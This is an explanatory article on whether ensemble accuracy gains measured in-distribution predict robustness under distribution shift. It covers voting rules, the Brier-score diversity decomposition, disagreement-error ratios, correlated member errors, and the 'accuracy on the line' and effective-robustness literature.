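# Do ensemble accuracy gains predict robustness under distribution shift?

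## What do ensembles, accuracy gains and distribution shift mean?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of trained models, called members, that together give one prediction. Developers usually average the members' outputs, and on most benchmarks the average is right more often than a typical member because mistakes that the members make independently tend to cancel. Benchmarks mostly measure this gain on test data from the same source as the training data. In use, however, a model that reads handwritten forms is given writing by people who were not in its training set, and a model that classifies wildlife photographs is given images from cameras installed after it was trained. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. Running five models takes roughly five times as much computation as running one, so it matters whether the accuracy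 gain on the benchmark predicts accuracy after a shift.

### From an image to a vote

A neural network that classifies images takes in the pixels as numbers and ends with one raw score per class, known as a logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ for $C$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

The softmax function converts a network's logits into probabilities, which are all positive and sum to one. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

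Soft voting averages these probabilities over the members and picks the class with the highest average. For $M$ members, the average for class $j$ is $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{i,j}$. Some ensembles average the logits instead, but Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, note that averaging probabilities is far more common. Weighted voting gives the members unequal weights in the average. In *Embedded ConvNet Ensembles*, a study of Arabic handwriting, El Khayati, Elouahbi and Semma (2026) set each member's weight in proportion to its accuracy on validation data, which are held back from training for such decisions.

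In hard voting, each member casts one vote for its top class, and the class with the most votes wins. This ignores the members' predicted probabilities. People often call it majority voting, but *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* (2020) points out that the usual rule is plurality voting, since the winner needs more votes than any other class, not more than half. The voting classifier in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, settles a tie by choosing the class that comes first in sorted order, according to the *Ensembles* section of its user guide.

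The two rules can disagree. Suppose three models look at a handwritten digit that could be a 1, a 7 or a 4, with these invented probabilities:

| | "1" | "7" | "4" | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Model C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 7 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 7 |

Hard voting gives 1, by two votes to one. Soft voting gives 7, because A and B assign only slightly more probability to 1 than to 7, while C assigns much more to 7. If A and B share the remaining weight equally, weighted soft voting gives 1 only when C's weight is below about 6%.

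When an ensemble's members are strong, it rarely matters whether their predictions are combined by averaging (soft voting) or by majority vote (hard voting). Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, compared weighted versions of the two rules on seven pairings of network and dataset, covering film reviews, small photographs and eye scans, and found that they never differed by more than about 0.2 percentage points. The gap can be much larger when members are weak. El Khayati and colleagues combined three versions of one small network, MnasNet, two of them poor, and got 87.7% on a set of Arabic characters with soft voting against 76.5% with hard voting. On the same characters, an ensemble of their better models did marginally better with hard voting, 97.4% against 97.2%.

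In soft voting, one confident member can outweigh two less confident ones, which helps only if its confidence is justified. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it correctly classifies about 90% of the images to which it assigns 90% confidence. The scikit-learn documentation therefore recommends soft voting for well-calibrated classifiers. The problem is worst when the members are different kinds of model. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compares three ways of combining models that work on different types of input. Averaging the raw probabilities did worst at every ensemble size. Averaging them after calibration, which divides each model's logits by a single number fitted on validation data, did better, and averaging the logits directly did best. A correction fitted on validation data from before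 a shift is not guaranteed to work on data from after it.

Many of the best-known experiments on ensembles and shift use deep ensembles. Hauptvogel and Igel use the term only for neural networks that share one structure and usually differ only because their starting weights and the order of their training examples are random. The members then have nearly equal accuracy, which matters when measuring an ensemble's accuracy gain.

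### What can change in the data

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Shifted accuracy, which many papers call out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, is accuracy on data from a changed source. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines a shift as any difference between training and test in the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$, $P_{\text{train}}(y,x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(y,x)$.

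Distribution shift takes many forms. For example, a model may learn letters from a few hundred people and then have to read forms from others who slant, join or abbreviate the same letters differently. Testing for this takes a writer-disjoint split, in which no writer appears in both the training and the test set. The sensor can also change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, includes 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, the automatic cameras that biologists leave in the field. The test photographs come from cameras that supplied no training pictures. Hospitals pose a similar problem, since different equipment can stain the same kind of tissue differently. For changes in input quality, the standard tests degrade ordinary test photographs. CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C, two such sets that Abe and colleagues used, add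 blur, fog and other effects at several strengths so that researchers can measure how accuracy falls as the damage grows.

Shifts can also be much less visible. Researchers collected and labelled two new test sets, CIFAR10.1 and ImageNetV2, by the same procedures as the originals, but networks trained on the original data tend to score lower on the new sets.

The examples so far change the pictures but not the correct label for any given picture. This is covariate shift (covariates are inputs): $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. Standard examples are a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), and a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Moreno-Torres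 and colleagues use the term more narrowly, only where the inputs determine the label, as when a customer's behaviour determines whether a card payment is fraud. In handwriting the label determines the input, because the writer has a letter in mind before writing it, so by their strict definitions a new style of writing the same letters would be concept shift. The looser sense, which applies whether or not the inputs determine the label, is more convenient for image recognition.

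Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, $P(y)$, while the examples within each class look the same as before. For example, a character recogniser trained on equal numbers of every letter faces label shift when it is used on running text, where some letters are more common than others. Label shift is easy to mistake for a change in robustness. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of class A and 80% of class B right. Its accuracy is 87.5% when the classes are equally common, but 83% when B makes up four fifths of the data, even though its accuracy on each class is unchanged. If an ensemble raises accuracy on class B to 84% and leaves class A unchanged, its gain is 2 points before the shift and 3.2 points after it. The increase in the gain comes entirely from the change in the mix of classes.

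The third change is in which cues go with which labels. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, call it spurious correlation and illustrate it with coloured shapes. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives an extreme version: the training data contain only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while in the test data every colour occurs equally often with every shape. A network that identifies shapes by colour alone is always right in-distribution but right only one time in three after the shift, and averaging ten such networks leaves the score at one in three. Colour here is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training but not after the shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a practical example, a roadside detector for self-driving cars that was trained on images from a game engine.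 The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, so the detector learned to rely on that texture and failed in a real car.

Spurious correlation differs from concept shift in the ordinary sense because the right answer stays the same, as a blue square is still a square. Under concept shift, the right answer changes, as the names for soft drinks do from one part of the United States to another. Neither an ensemble nor a single model can be expected to follow such a change without new labels.

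Real shifts mix these types and vary in how far they depart from the training data. Koh and colleagues distinguish new domains, such as cameras or hospitals absent from training, from changes in the proportions of domains that training did include. Even a change in proportions can be severe. A model that classified land use from satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, although its training data included both regions.

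### Three questions about a gain

People who say that ensembles "are robust" may mean any of three things:

- (a) Does the ensemble beat its members on shifted data?
- (b) Does the size of its in-distribution gain predict the size of its shifted gain?
- (c) Does it do better on shifted data than a single model with the same in-distribution accuracy?

The answers to (a) and (c) can differ for the same ensemble. Suppose its members score 90% in-distribution and 70% after a shift, while the ensemble and a larger single network both score 92% and 74%. The ensemble beats its members on shifted data, so the answer to (a) is yes. It does no better than the larger network, so its higher in-distribution accuracy fully accounts for its gain after the shift, and the answer to (c) is no. Researchers use "effective robustness" to mean accuracy on shifted data beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts,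 and measuring it requires other single models for comparison. Question (b) asks whether the ensembles that gain most before a shift also gain most after it, so one ensemble cannot answer it.

The weather results in *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) illustrate how much a typical experiment can establish. The researchers trained ten models, built from decision trees and differing only in random seed, to predict the type of precipitation from weather-station measurements and forecasts. The in-distribution data came from tropical, dry and mild climates, and the shifted data came from snowy and polar climates later in the year. The experiment used two pairs of test sets.

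| Test data | Average single model | Ensemble | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, in-distribution | 67.0% | 68.5% | 1.5 | 4.5% |
| Development, shifted | 47.5% | 50.3% | 2.8 | 5.3% |
| Evaluation, in-distribution | 66.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 4.5% |
| Evaluation, shifted | 44.5% | 46.7% | 2.2 | 4.0% |

The ensemble beat its average member on both shifted sets, which answers (a). On (b), the table gives only a reason for caution, since the same 1.5-point gain went with a gain of 2.8 points under one shift and 2.2 under another. Whether the gain grew also depends on the unit. On the evaluation data, it rose in percentage points but fell as a share of the errors that could be removed. The comparison includes no single model with 68.5% in-distribution accuracy, so it can't be used to answer (c).

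### Gain over what?

"Gain" in that table means the ensemble's accuracy minus the average accuracy of its members. The other common baseline is the best member. Because the best member is at least as accurate as the average, the gain over it is never larger, and it can be negative even when the gain over the average is large.

The MnasNet ensemble of El Khayati and colleagues beat its average member but not its best one. Its three members, the same network trained in three different ways, scored 90.3%, 26.2% and 72.7%, an average of 63.1%. The soft-voting ensemble scored 87.7%, which is 24.6 points above the average and 2.6 points below the best member. For their main results, the researchers compare their ensembles with the best member, and the gains are 0.4 points on two of their three datasets and 1.3 points on the third.

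When ensemble members differ only in random seed, it hardly matters whether the ensemble is compared with its members' average or with its best member. The ten weather models had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points in-distribution and about 0.2 on the shifted data, so the best can have been only slightly ahead of the average. The average is also the natural baseline in this case, since a developer who trains one model should expect that result. When members differ in design or training method, the best member is the fairer baseline, because a developer who has all of them could deploy that one.

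The member that was best before a shift may not be best after it. A developer without labelled data from the new source can only pick the member that scored highest on in-distribution validation data. Comparing the ensemble with the member that scores highest on the shifted test set is a harder test for the ensemble, but the developer could not have known in advance which member that would be.

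## Why does averaging models raise accuracy, and what can a shift do to the gain?

Averaging models helps because their mistakes partly cancel. For the Brier score, one way of scoring predictions, the cancellation follows an exact formula that holds for every image, before or after a shift. Accuracy has no such formula, and the gain depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, which a shift can change.

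### An exact gain in the Brier score

The Brier score is the sum, over the classes, of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. If $f_i$ is member $i$'s list of class probabilities for an image, and $\mathbf{1}_y$ is the list with 1 for the correct class $y$ and 0 for every other class, the member's score is $\|f_i-\mathbf{1}_y\|^2$. It ranges from 0, for full confidence in the correct class, to 2, for full confidence in a wrong one.

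Soft voting predicts the mean of the members' lists, $\bar f$. Each member's error splits into its distance from the ensemble and the ensemble's own error:

$$f_i-\mathbf{1}_y=(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-\mathbf{1}_y)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the $M$ members gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is zero, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. What remains is

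$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|f_i-\mathbf{1}_y\|^2}_{\text{average member}}=\underbrace{\|\bar f-\mathbf{1}_y\|^2}_{\text{ensemble}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|f_i-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance among members}}$$

The ensemble's Brier score is lower than the average member's by exactly the variance among the members. Krogh and Vedelsby proved the equivalent result for numerical predictions in 1994. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, note that people often wrongly cite their result to explain why all ensembles work, although it requires squared error and plain averaging. Abe and colleagues derive the version for class probabilities and note that it holds for each image separately.

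The three models that disagreed about a handwritten digit illustrate the formula. If the digit is a 7, their Brier scores are 0.555, 0.577 and 0.015, an average of 0.382, and the ensemble scores 0.290. If the digit is a 1, the average is 0.876 and the ensemble scores 0.784. The difference is 0.092 both times because it equals the variance among the members' predictions, which does not depend on the label. A developer can therefore measure the Brier gain on unlabelled images from a new source. The gain does not show whether the ensemble's predictions are good, and in the second case they are poor.

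Abe and colleagues measured this variance for ensembles of five networks and found that it tended to be higher on shifted images than on in-distribution ones, so the Brier gain tended to grow as well. Most of the increase occurred because the shifted sets contained more images on which single networks were unsure. Among images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, the variance was nearly the same before and after the shift.

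Increasing the variance among an ensemble's members doesn't necessarily improve the ensemble, because it usually also changes the average member's score and can worsen it by more than the ensemble recovers. Wood and colleagues therefore treat diversity as a trade-off against the quality of the members and argue against maximising it.

### Why accuracy carries no guarantee

In the digit example, the predictions, their variance and the Brier gain are the same whichever label is correct, but the accuracy gain depends on the label. If the digit is a 7, averaging helps, because the ensemble is right and only one of the three members is. If it is a 1, averaging hurts, because the ensemble is wrong and two members are right.

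The Brier score is convex, so an ensemble that averages its members' predictions never scores worse than the members do on average. The same holds for cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct class, but there the size of the gain depends on the label, which it does not for the Brier score. Classification error is a step function, which is 0 while the correct class has the highest probability and jumps to 1 when another class overtakes it, so averaging can either correct a prediction or make it wrong.

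Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, worked out what this means for larger ensembles. For a convex measure, each extra member improves the expected score or leaves it unchanged, provided the members are interchangeable, as they are in a deep ensemble. For classification error, the effect depends on the image. If an ensemble with unlimited members would classify the image correctly, the expected error on it eventually falls with each added member, under some technical conditions. If that ensemble would give the true class the lowest score of all, the expected error eventually rises.

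They illustrated this with 443 test photographs of skin lesions, which a network had to classify as melanoma or a benign growth. The ensemble members were copies of one network with different units randomly switched off (dropout). As they added members, cross-entropy fell steadily, but accuracy over the whole test set showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that an ensemble with unlimited members would get right and fell on the rest, and these changes partly offset each other.

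A shift can shrink an ensemble's gain by increasing the share of images that its members usually get wrong. Suppose there are two classes and five members that vote independently on each image. On clear images, each member is right 90% of the time and the majority 99.1%. On misleading images, each member is right only 40% of the time and the majority 31.7%. If a tenth of the images are misleading, the average member scores 85% and the ensemble 92.4%. If a shift raises the misleading share to 40%, the average member scores 70% and the ensemble 72.2%. The gain falls from 7.4 points to 2.2, although the members still vote independently and are as accurate on each kind of image as before.

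### Disagreement relative to error

Without a guarantee, the next best thing is a predictor of the gain. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, propose one for hard voting. They measure the gain as the share of the average member's error that the majority vote removes, which they call the ensemble improvement rate:

$$\text{EIR}=\frac{\text{average error}-\text{ensemble error}}{\text{average error}}$$

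Their predictor is the disagreement-error ratio (DER), the rate at which two randomly chosen members give different answers, divided by the average error. Two members can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so the ratio cannot exceed 2. For $K$ classes, they prove that

$$\text{DER}\;\ge\;\text{EIR}\;\ge\;\frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{DER}-\frac{3K-4}{K}$$

The upper bound holds because a majority vote can be right where a member is wrong only if the two differ, and members differ from the majority no more often than they differ from each other. If members are wrong on 10% of images and disagree on 6%, the disagreement-error ratio (DER) is 0.6, and voting can remove at most 60% of the errors. With ten classes, the lower bound is 1.8 × DER − 2.6, which guarantees a gain only when DER is above about 1.44.

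The result depends on a condition that Theisen and colleagues call competence. Roughly, images on which a narrow majority of members is right must be at least as common as images on which a similarly narrow majority is wrong. Without competence, the majority vote can have a higher error than the average member. For example, if two of five members are always right and the other three are wrong on the same 10% of images, the average error is 6% but the majority is wrong 10% of the time. In the worst case, the vote has twice the error of the average member. Such ensembles seem to be rare. Theisen and colleagues found that competence held for their image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR10.1 and some of the corrupted sets in CIFAR10-C. It failed slightly on two of seven language tasks, but this may be noise because the test sets were small.

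The ratio also tracked the gain in practice. When the researchers varied the size of the models in eight settings, the correlation between the ratio and the improvement rate was at least 0.96 in six of them and about 0.8 in the two that used a thyroid disease dataset. The slope differed between kinds of model on the same data, so the same ratio can correspond to different gains. Networks large enough to fit every training example perfectly, as many modern networks are, had lower ratios and gained less from voting. *OxEnsemble* (2025), a study of fair ensembles for small datasets, builds on the same ratio and condition.

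The ratio of members' disagreement to their error, measured on the usual test set, may not hold after a shift, because the shift changes both quantities. Suppose that error rises from 5% to 25% while disagreement rises from 5% to 15%, so the ratio falls from 1 to 0.6. The most that voting could gain rises from 5 points to 15, but the largest share of errors it could remove falls from 100% to 60%. A developer with only unlabelled images from the new source can measure disagreement but not error, and so cannot calculate the new ratio.

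### Errors that members share

An invented example shows why the in-distribution gain can be a poor guide. Each member has a score for the correct answer on each image, and it is right when that score is above zero. The score is the sum of a mean $m$, which is the same for all images; a noise term with variance $s$, which varies between images but is the same for every member; and a noise term with variance $p$, which is drawn separately for each member. Both noise terms are normally distributed.

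Averaging $M$ members leaves the mean and the shared noise as they were and divides the variance of the private noise by $M$. The averaged score therefore has mean $m$ and variance $s+p/M$, and the ensemble is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{s+p/M}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table compares one model with five, before a shift and after two different shifts.

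| | $m$ | $s$ | $p$ | One model | Five models | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 99.5% | 1.8 | 78% |
| Shift A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 76.0% | 86.8% | 10.8 | 45% |
| Shift B | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 76.0% | 78.5% | 2.5 | 10% |

The two shifts lower a single model's accuracy by the same amount and differ only in whether the added noise is independent across members or shared by them. Under shift A, unfamiliar images make each member err in its own way, and averaging recovers much of the lost accuracy. Under shift B, they make the members err together, as they might if all of them had learned the same shortcut, so adding members would barely help. With unlimited members, accuracy would reach 92.1% under A but only 79.3% under B.

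Both shifts start from the same 1.8-point gain, and a single model's accuracy on labelled shifted data is 76.0% under each, so neither measure can distinguish between them. Two members disagree, meaning that exactly one of them is right, on about 31% of images under A and 18% under B. The disagreement-error ratio is 1.6 in-distribution, 1.3 under A and 0.7 under B, and the share of errors removed falls in the same order.

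The gain in points, however, is larger after both shifts than before. A researcher who looked only at this gain could conclude that the ensemble had become more useful under shift B, although it removes a tenth of the errors there, compared with more than three quarters before the shift. Part of the growth is arithmetic, since a model that is already 97.7% accurate can gain at most 2.3 points.

Statisticians have an established counterpart to this example. Ueda and Nakano showed in 1996 that the expected squared error of an averaged prediction, as Wood and colleagues restate it, is the sum of three terms: the bias of the ensemble, $1/M$ times the members' average variance, and $(1-1/M)$ times their average covariance. The variance term vanishes as members are added, but the covariance term does not. In the example, the variance of a member's score is $s+p$ and the covariance between two members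 is $s$, which gives

$$\frac{s+p}{M}+\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)s=s+\frac{p}{M}$$

The setting is slightly different, since Ueda and Nakano consider a fixed input and let the training vary, but the algebra is the same.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a model's predictions over every way its training could have gone. Wood and colleagues show that an ensemble whose members all have the same design has the same bias as its average member. Averaging networks of the same design trained from different random starts therefore does not remove a shortcut that nearly all of them learn. Combining sufficiently different designs can reduce bias, but their formula does not guarantee that the members will differ in a way that helps after a particular shift.

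Two members of an ensemble share all their errors when one is a copy of the other. Mattei and Garreau consider two independent members and add a third that is identical to the first. The ensemble's expected score on any convex measure then gets worse or stays the same, because the first member's mistakes count twice.

### A theory of ensembles where training data are thin

The example assumes a level of shared noise, but a theory of a particular kind of model can derive what a shift does to the gain. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) does this for covariate shift, where only the inputs change. The models it covers resemble random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees.

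Each member randomly divides the space of possible inputs into cells and predicts a test point's label by averaging the labels of the training points in the same cell. The ensemble pools the training points from every member's cell that contains the test point and averages their labels, counting a training point once for each of these cells it lies in. This differs slightly from soft voting because members whose cells hold more training points get more weight.

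Averaging over partitions helps most where training data are sparse. If a test point falls in a region that was rare in training, its cell in one random partition may contain one training point or none, and the prediction is then little better than a single noisy label. Its cells in other partitions have different boundaries and contain other training points, so the average draws on more labels and has less noise.

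To measure how severe a shift is for such an ensemble, the researchers use the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\nu\!\left(Z_X^1\cup\dots\cup Z_X^M\right)}\right]$$

Here $X$ is a random test point, $Z_X^m$ is the cell that contains it in member $m$'s partition, and $\nu$ is the probability that a random training point lands in a given region. The quantity is large when many test points fall where training points are unlikely. Adding a member never shrinks the combined region, so the quantity never rises as the ensemble grows. The quantity and the label noise together give an upper bound on the variance of the ensemble's predictions.

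The need for larger ensembles under harsher shifts comes from a one-dimensional test case. The test points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the density of the training points is proportional to $x^\alpha$, so they become scarce near 0. A larger $\alpha$ means a harsher shift. With $\alpha=2$, a tenth of the test points lie below 0.1 but only one in a thousand training points does. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly prove two results:

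- With $M\le\alpha$ members, the severity measure is infinite.
- With $M\ge\alpha+2$ members, the ensemble's error falls at the best possible rate as training data are added, meaning the fastest rate that any method can guarantee for problems of this kind.

For $\alpha=2$, then, four members are enough, and for $\alpha=5$, seven are.

A rough calculation shows why the threshold is $M > \alpha$. Suppose a test point lies within a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ of 0, which has probability about $\varepsilon$, and every member's cell also ends within about $\varepsilon$ of 0, which has probability about $\varepsilon^M$ because the partitions are independent. The region then contains about $\varepsilon^{\alpha+1}$ of the training data, and the measure divides by that share. Such cases therefore contribute about $\varepsilon^{M+1}/\varepsilon^{\alpha+1}=\varepsilon^{M-\alpha}$, which shrinks with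 $\varepsilon$ only if $M$ is greater than $\alpha$, because with fewer members all the cells are too likely to be tiny at once.

Even a large enough ensemble does not remove the shift's effect on error. For a function with bounded slope, the expected squared error falls in proportion to $n^{-2/(2+\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of training points, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ without the shift. With $\alpha=2$, a hundred times more data cuts the error by a factor of about 10, compared with about 22 without the shift.

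The two results also make a weaker case for larger ensembles than they appear to. An infinite severity measure makes the researchers' bound useless for small ensembles, but it does not prove that small ensembles learn more slowly. The bound also contains a factor that grows with $M$, so it supports using enough members rather than as many as possible.

The theory's assumptions limit how far it applies to image recognition. The cuts cannot depend on the training data, which rules out neural networks, because they learn their features from the data, and ordinary random forests, because they choose their cuts to fit the labels. The error is squared error on a numerical label, not classification accuracy. The proof that more severe shifts call for more ensemble members covers only one-dimensional inputs.

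Two further assumptions rule out most of the harm that shortcuts do. The first is that the training data cover, at least thinly, every region where test points can fall. In the coloured shapes example, a blue square lies outside the covered region because the training data contained red squares but no blue ones. The second is that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, and Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly leave changes in that relation to future work.

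The theory therefore describes cases like shift A, where scarce data make the members' predictions noisy in different ways and averaging reduces the noise. It does not cover cases like shift B, where networks trained on the same images learn the same misleading cue. Experiments are needed to show which mechanism dominates for neural networks, and Abe and colleagues found that deep ensembles follow the same trend between in-distribution and shifted accuracy as single networks.

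## How well does accuracy on the usual test set predict accuracy on shifted data?

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that on many shifts, the shifted accuracy of single models rises with their in-distribution accuracy, closely enough to be estimated from it whatever the model's design. On a few shifts, in-distribution accuracy gave almost no information about shifted accuracy. Later researchers have found shifts on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have lower shifted accuracy, and some argue that the standard benchmarks mostly leave such shifts out.

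### Thousands of models near one line

Miller and colleagues plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They also differed in random seed, optimisation method and amount of training data. The experiments involved more than 3,000 models and 100,000 evaluations, including evaluations of partly trained versions.

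Raw accuracies on the usual test set and on shifted data cannot follow a sloping straight line over their whole range, because neither can pass 100%. The researchers therefore plotted both on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches differences near 100%, so the step from 95% to 96% is more than three times as long as the step from 70% to 71%.

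The table gives the $R^2$ of each straight-line fit, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy (on the probit scale) that the line accounts for. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that every model lay exactly on the line.

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | CIFAR10.1, a newly collected test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
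| CIFAR-10 | The same test photographs with added fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test photographs with changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

"Pretrained" here means that the network learned from ImageNet before the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the wildlife photographs.

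Even when $R^2$ is high, models typically lose accuracy under the shift, but the loss is predictable from their in-distribution accuracy. Older theory does not imply this predictability. It bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a measure of the distance between the two data distributions, so when the distributions are far apart, two models with equal in-distribution accuracy could have very different shifted accuracies.

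Most of the usual ways to improve a model move it along the line. On CIFAR10.2, another recollected test set, Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation and optimiser settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained others on between 1% and 80% of the data. $R^2$ was 0.99 each time. They found the same on four other shifts, including fog and the satellite images.

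Mania and Sra propose that models' accuracies on the two test sets will follow a common trend if the shift does not greatly change how likely each kind of example is, and if a weaker model is seldom right on an example that a stronger model gets wrong. The stronger model then gets right nearly everything the weaker one does, and more, on both test sets.

*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on images with gradually increasing changes, also found that in-distribution and shifted accuracy were correlated. Larger versions of DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, lost less accuracy than smaller ones. When in-distribution accuracy was controlled for, however, the correlation between model size and shifted accuracy was −0.358, meaning that larger versions tended to do slightly worse after the shift than smaller ones with the same in-distribution accuracy.

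### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line, a high shifted accuracy is not by itself a sign of robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore introduced effective robustness in 2020. For a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$, fitted to a group of ordinary single models, it is

$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}-\Phi\!\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})+b\right)$$

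Suppose the line for some shift is $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=0.9\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})-0.3$. The table shows what this line predicts when in-distribution accuracy rises by one point from different starting levels.

| In-distribution accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Predicted shifted gain (points) | Errors removed, in-distribution | Errors removed, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
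| 70% → 71% | 56.8% → 57.8% | 1.0 | 3% | 2% |
| 95% → 96% | 88.1% → 89.9% | 1.8 | 20% | 15% |
| 97% → 98% | 91.8% → 93.9% | 2.1 | 33% | 26% |

If an ensemble raises accuracy from 95% to 96% in-distribution and from 88.1% to 89.9% on the shifted data, its gain is almost twice as large after the shift. Its effective robustness is still zero, because any single model with 96% in-distribution accuracy would be expected to do as well. A gain that grows after a shift is therefore not evidence of extra robustness. On this line, an ensemble that gained one point over its members on both test sets would have negative effective robustness, because its 89.1% on the shifted data would be 0.8 points below the line.

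The line also gives a qualified answer to question (b), whether an ensemble's gain before a shift predicts its gain after it. The gain is predictive if ensembles and their members fall on the same line, but the prediction also requires the starting accuracy and the line's slope and intercept. Abe and colleagues' finding about deep ensembles suggests that ensembles and their members often do fall on the same line.

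An $R^2$ close to 1 describes the fit over the whole range of models, which may run from very weak to very strong, so the remaining deviations from the line can still matter for gains as small as those of most ensembles. Suppose the models' shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. An $R^2$ of 0.996 then leaves a typical deviation of about 0.03, which is about 1 point of accuracy for a model that scores around 75% after the shift. With an $R^2$ of 0.881, the typical deviation is about 5.5 points. An ensemble one point above the line might therefore be no more robust than an ordinary model that happens to lie there, and only repeated comparisons could distinguish the two.

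Fitting the line also requires choosing the single models that define it and collecting labels for the shifted data. Methods that estimate shifted accuracy from unlabelled images can only partly replace those labels, because *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they work on synthetic corruptions but not well on natural shifts.

### Why a line appears, and what bends it

Miller and colleagues offer a simple setting in which the line can be proved. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers with mean $y\mu$ and normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by its weights $\theta$, adds up the products and predicts the sign of the total. If the weights have length 1, its accuracy is

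$$\text{acc}_{\text{in}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The shift rescales the mean, moves it in a random direction $\Delta$ and rescales the noise, so that $\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$ and $\sigma'=\gamma\sigma$. Putting the new values into the formula and applying the probit transform gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta^\top\Delta$$

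Every linear classifier therefore lies on a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$, apart from the last term. That term is small when the input has many dimensions, because a random direction is then nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The theorem makes this exact. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier's distance from the line is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

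The researchers simulated a case with 100,000 dimensions, $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$. If $\sigma$ is 1, a classifier that is 95% accurate before this shift will be about 87.5% accurate after it, and with 95% probability the estimate is off by less than 0.1 percentage points. Nearest-neighbour classifiers also followed the line in the simulation, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

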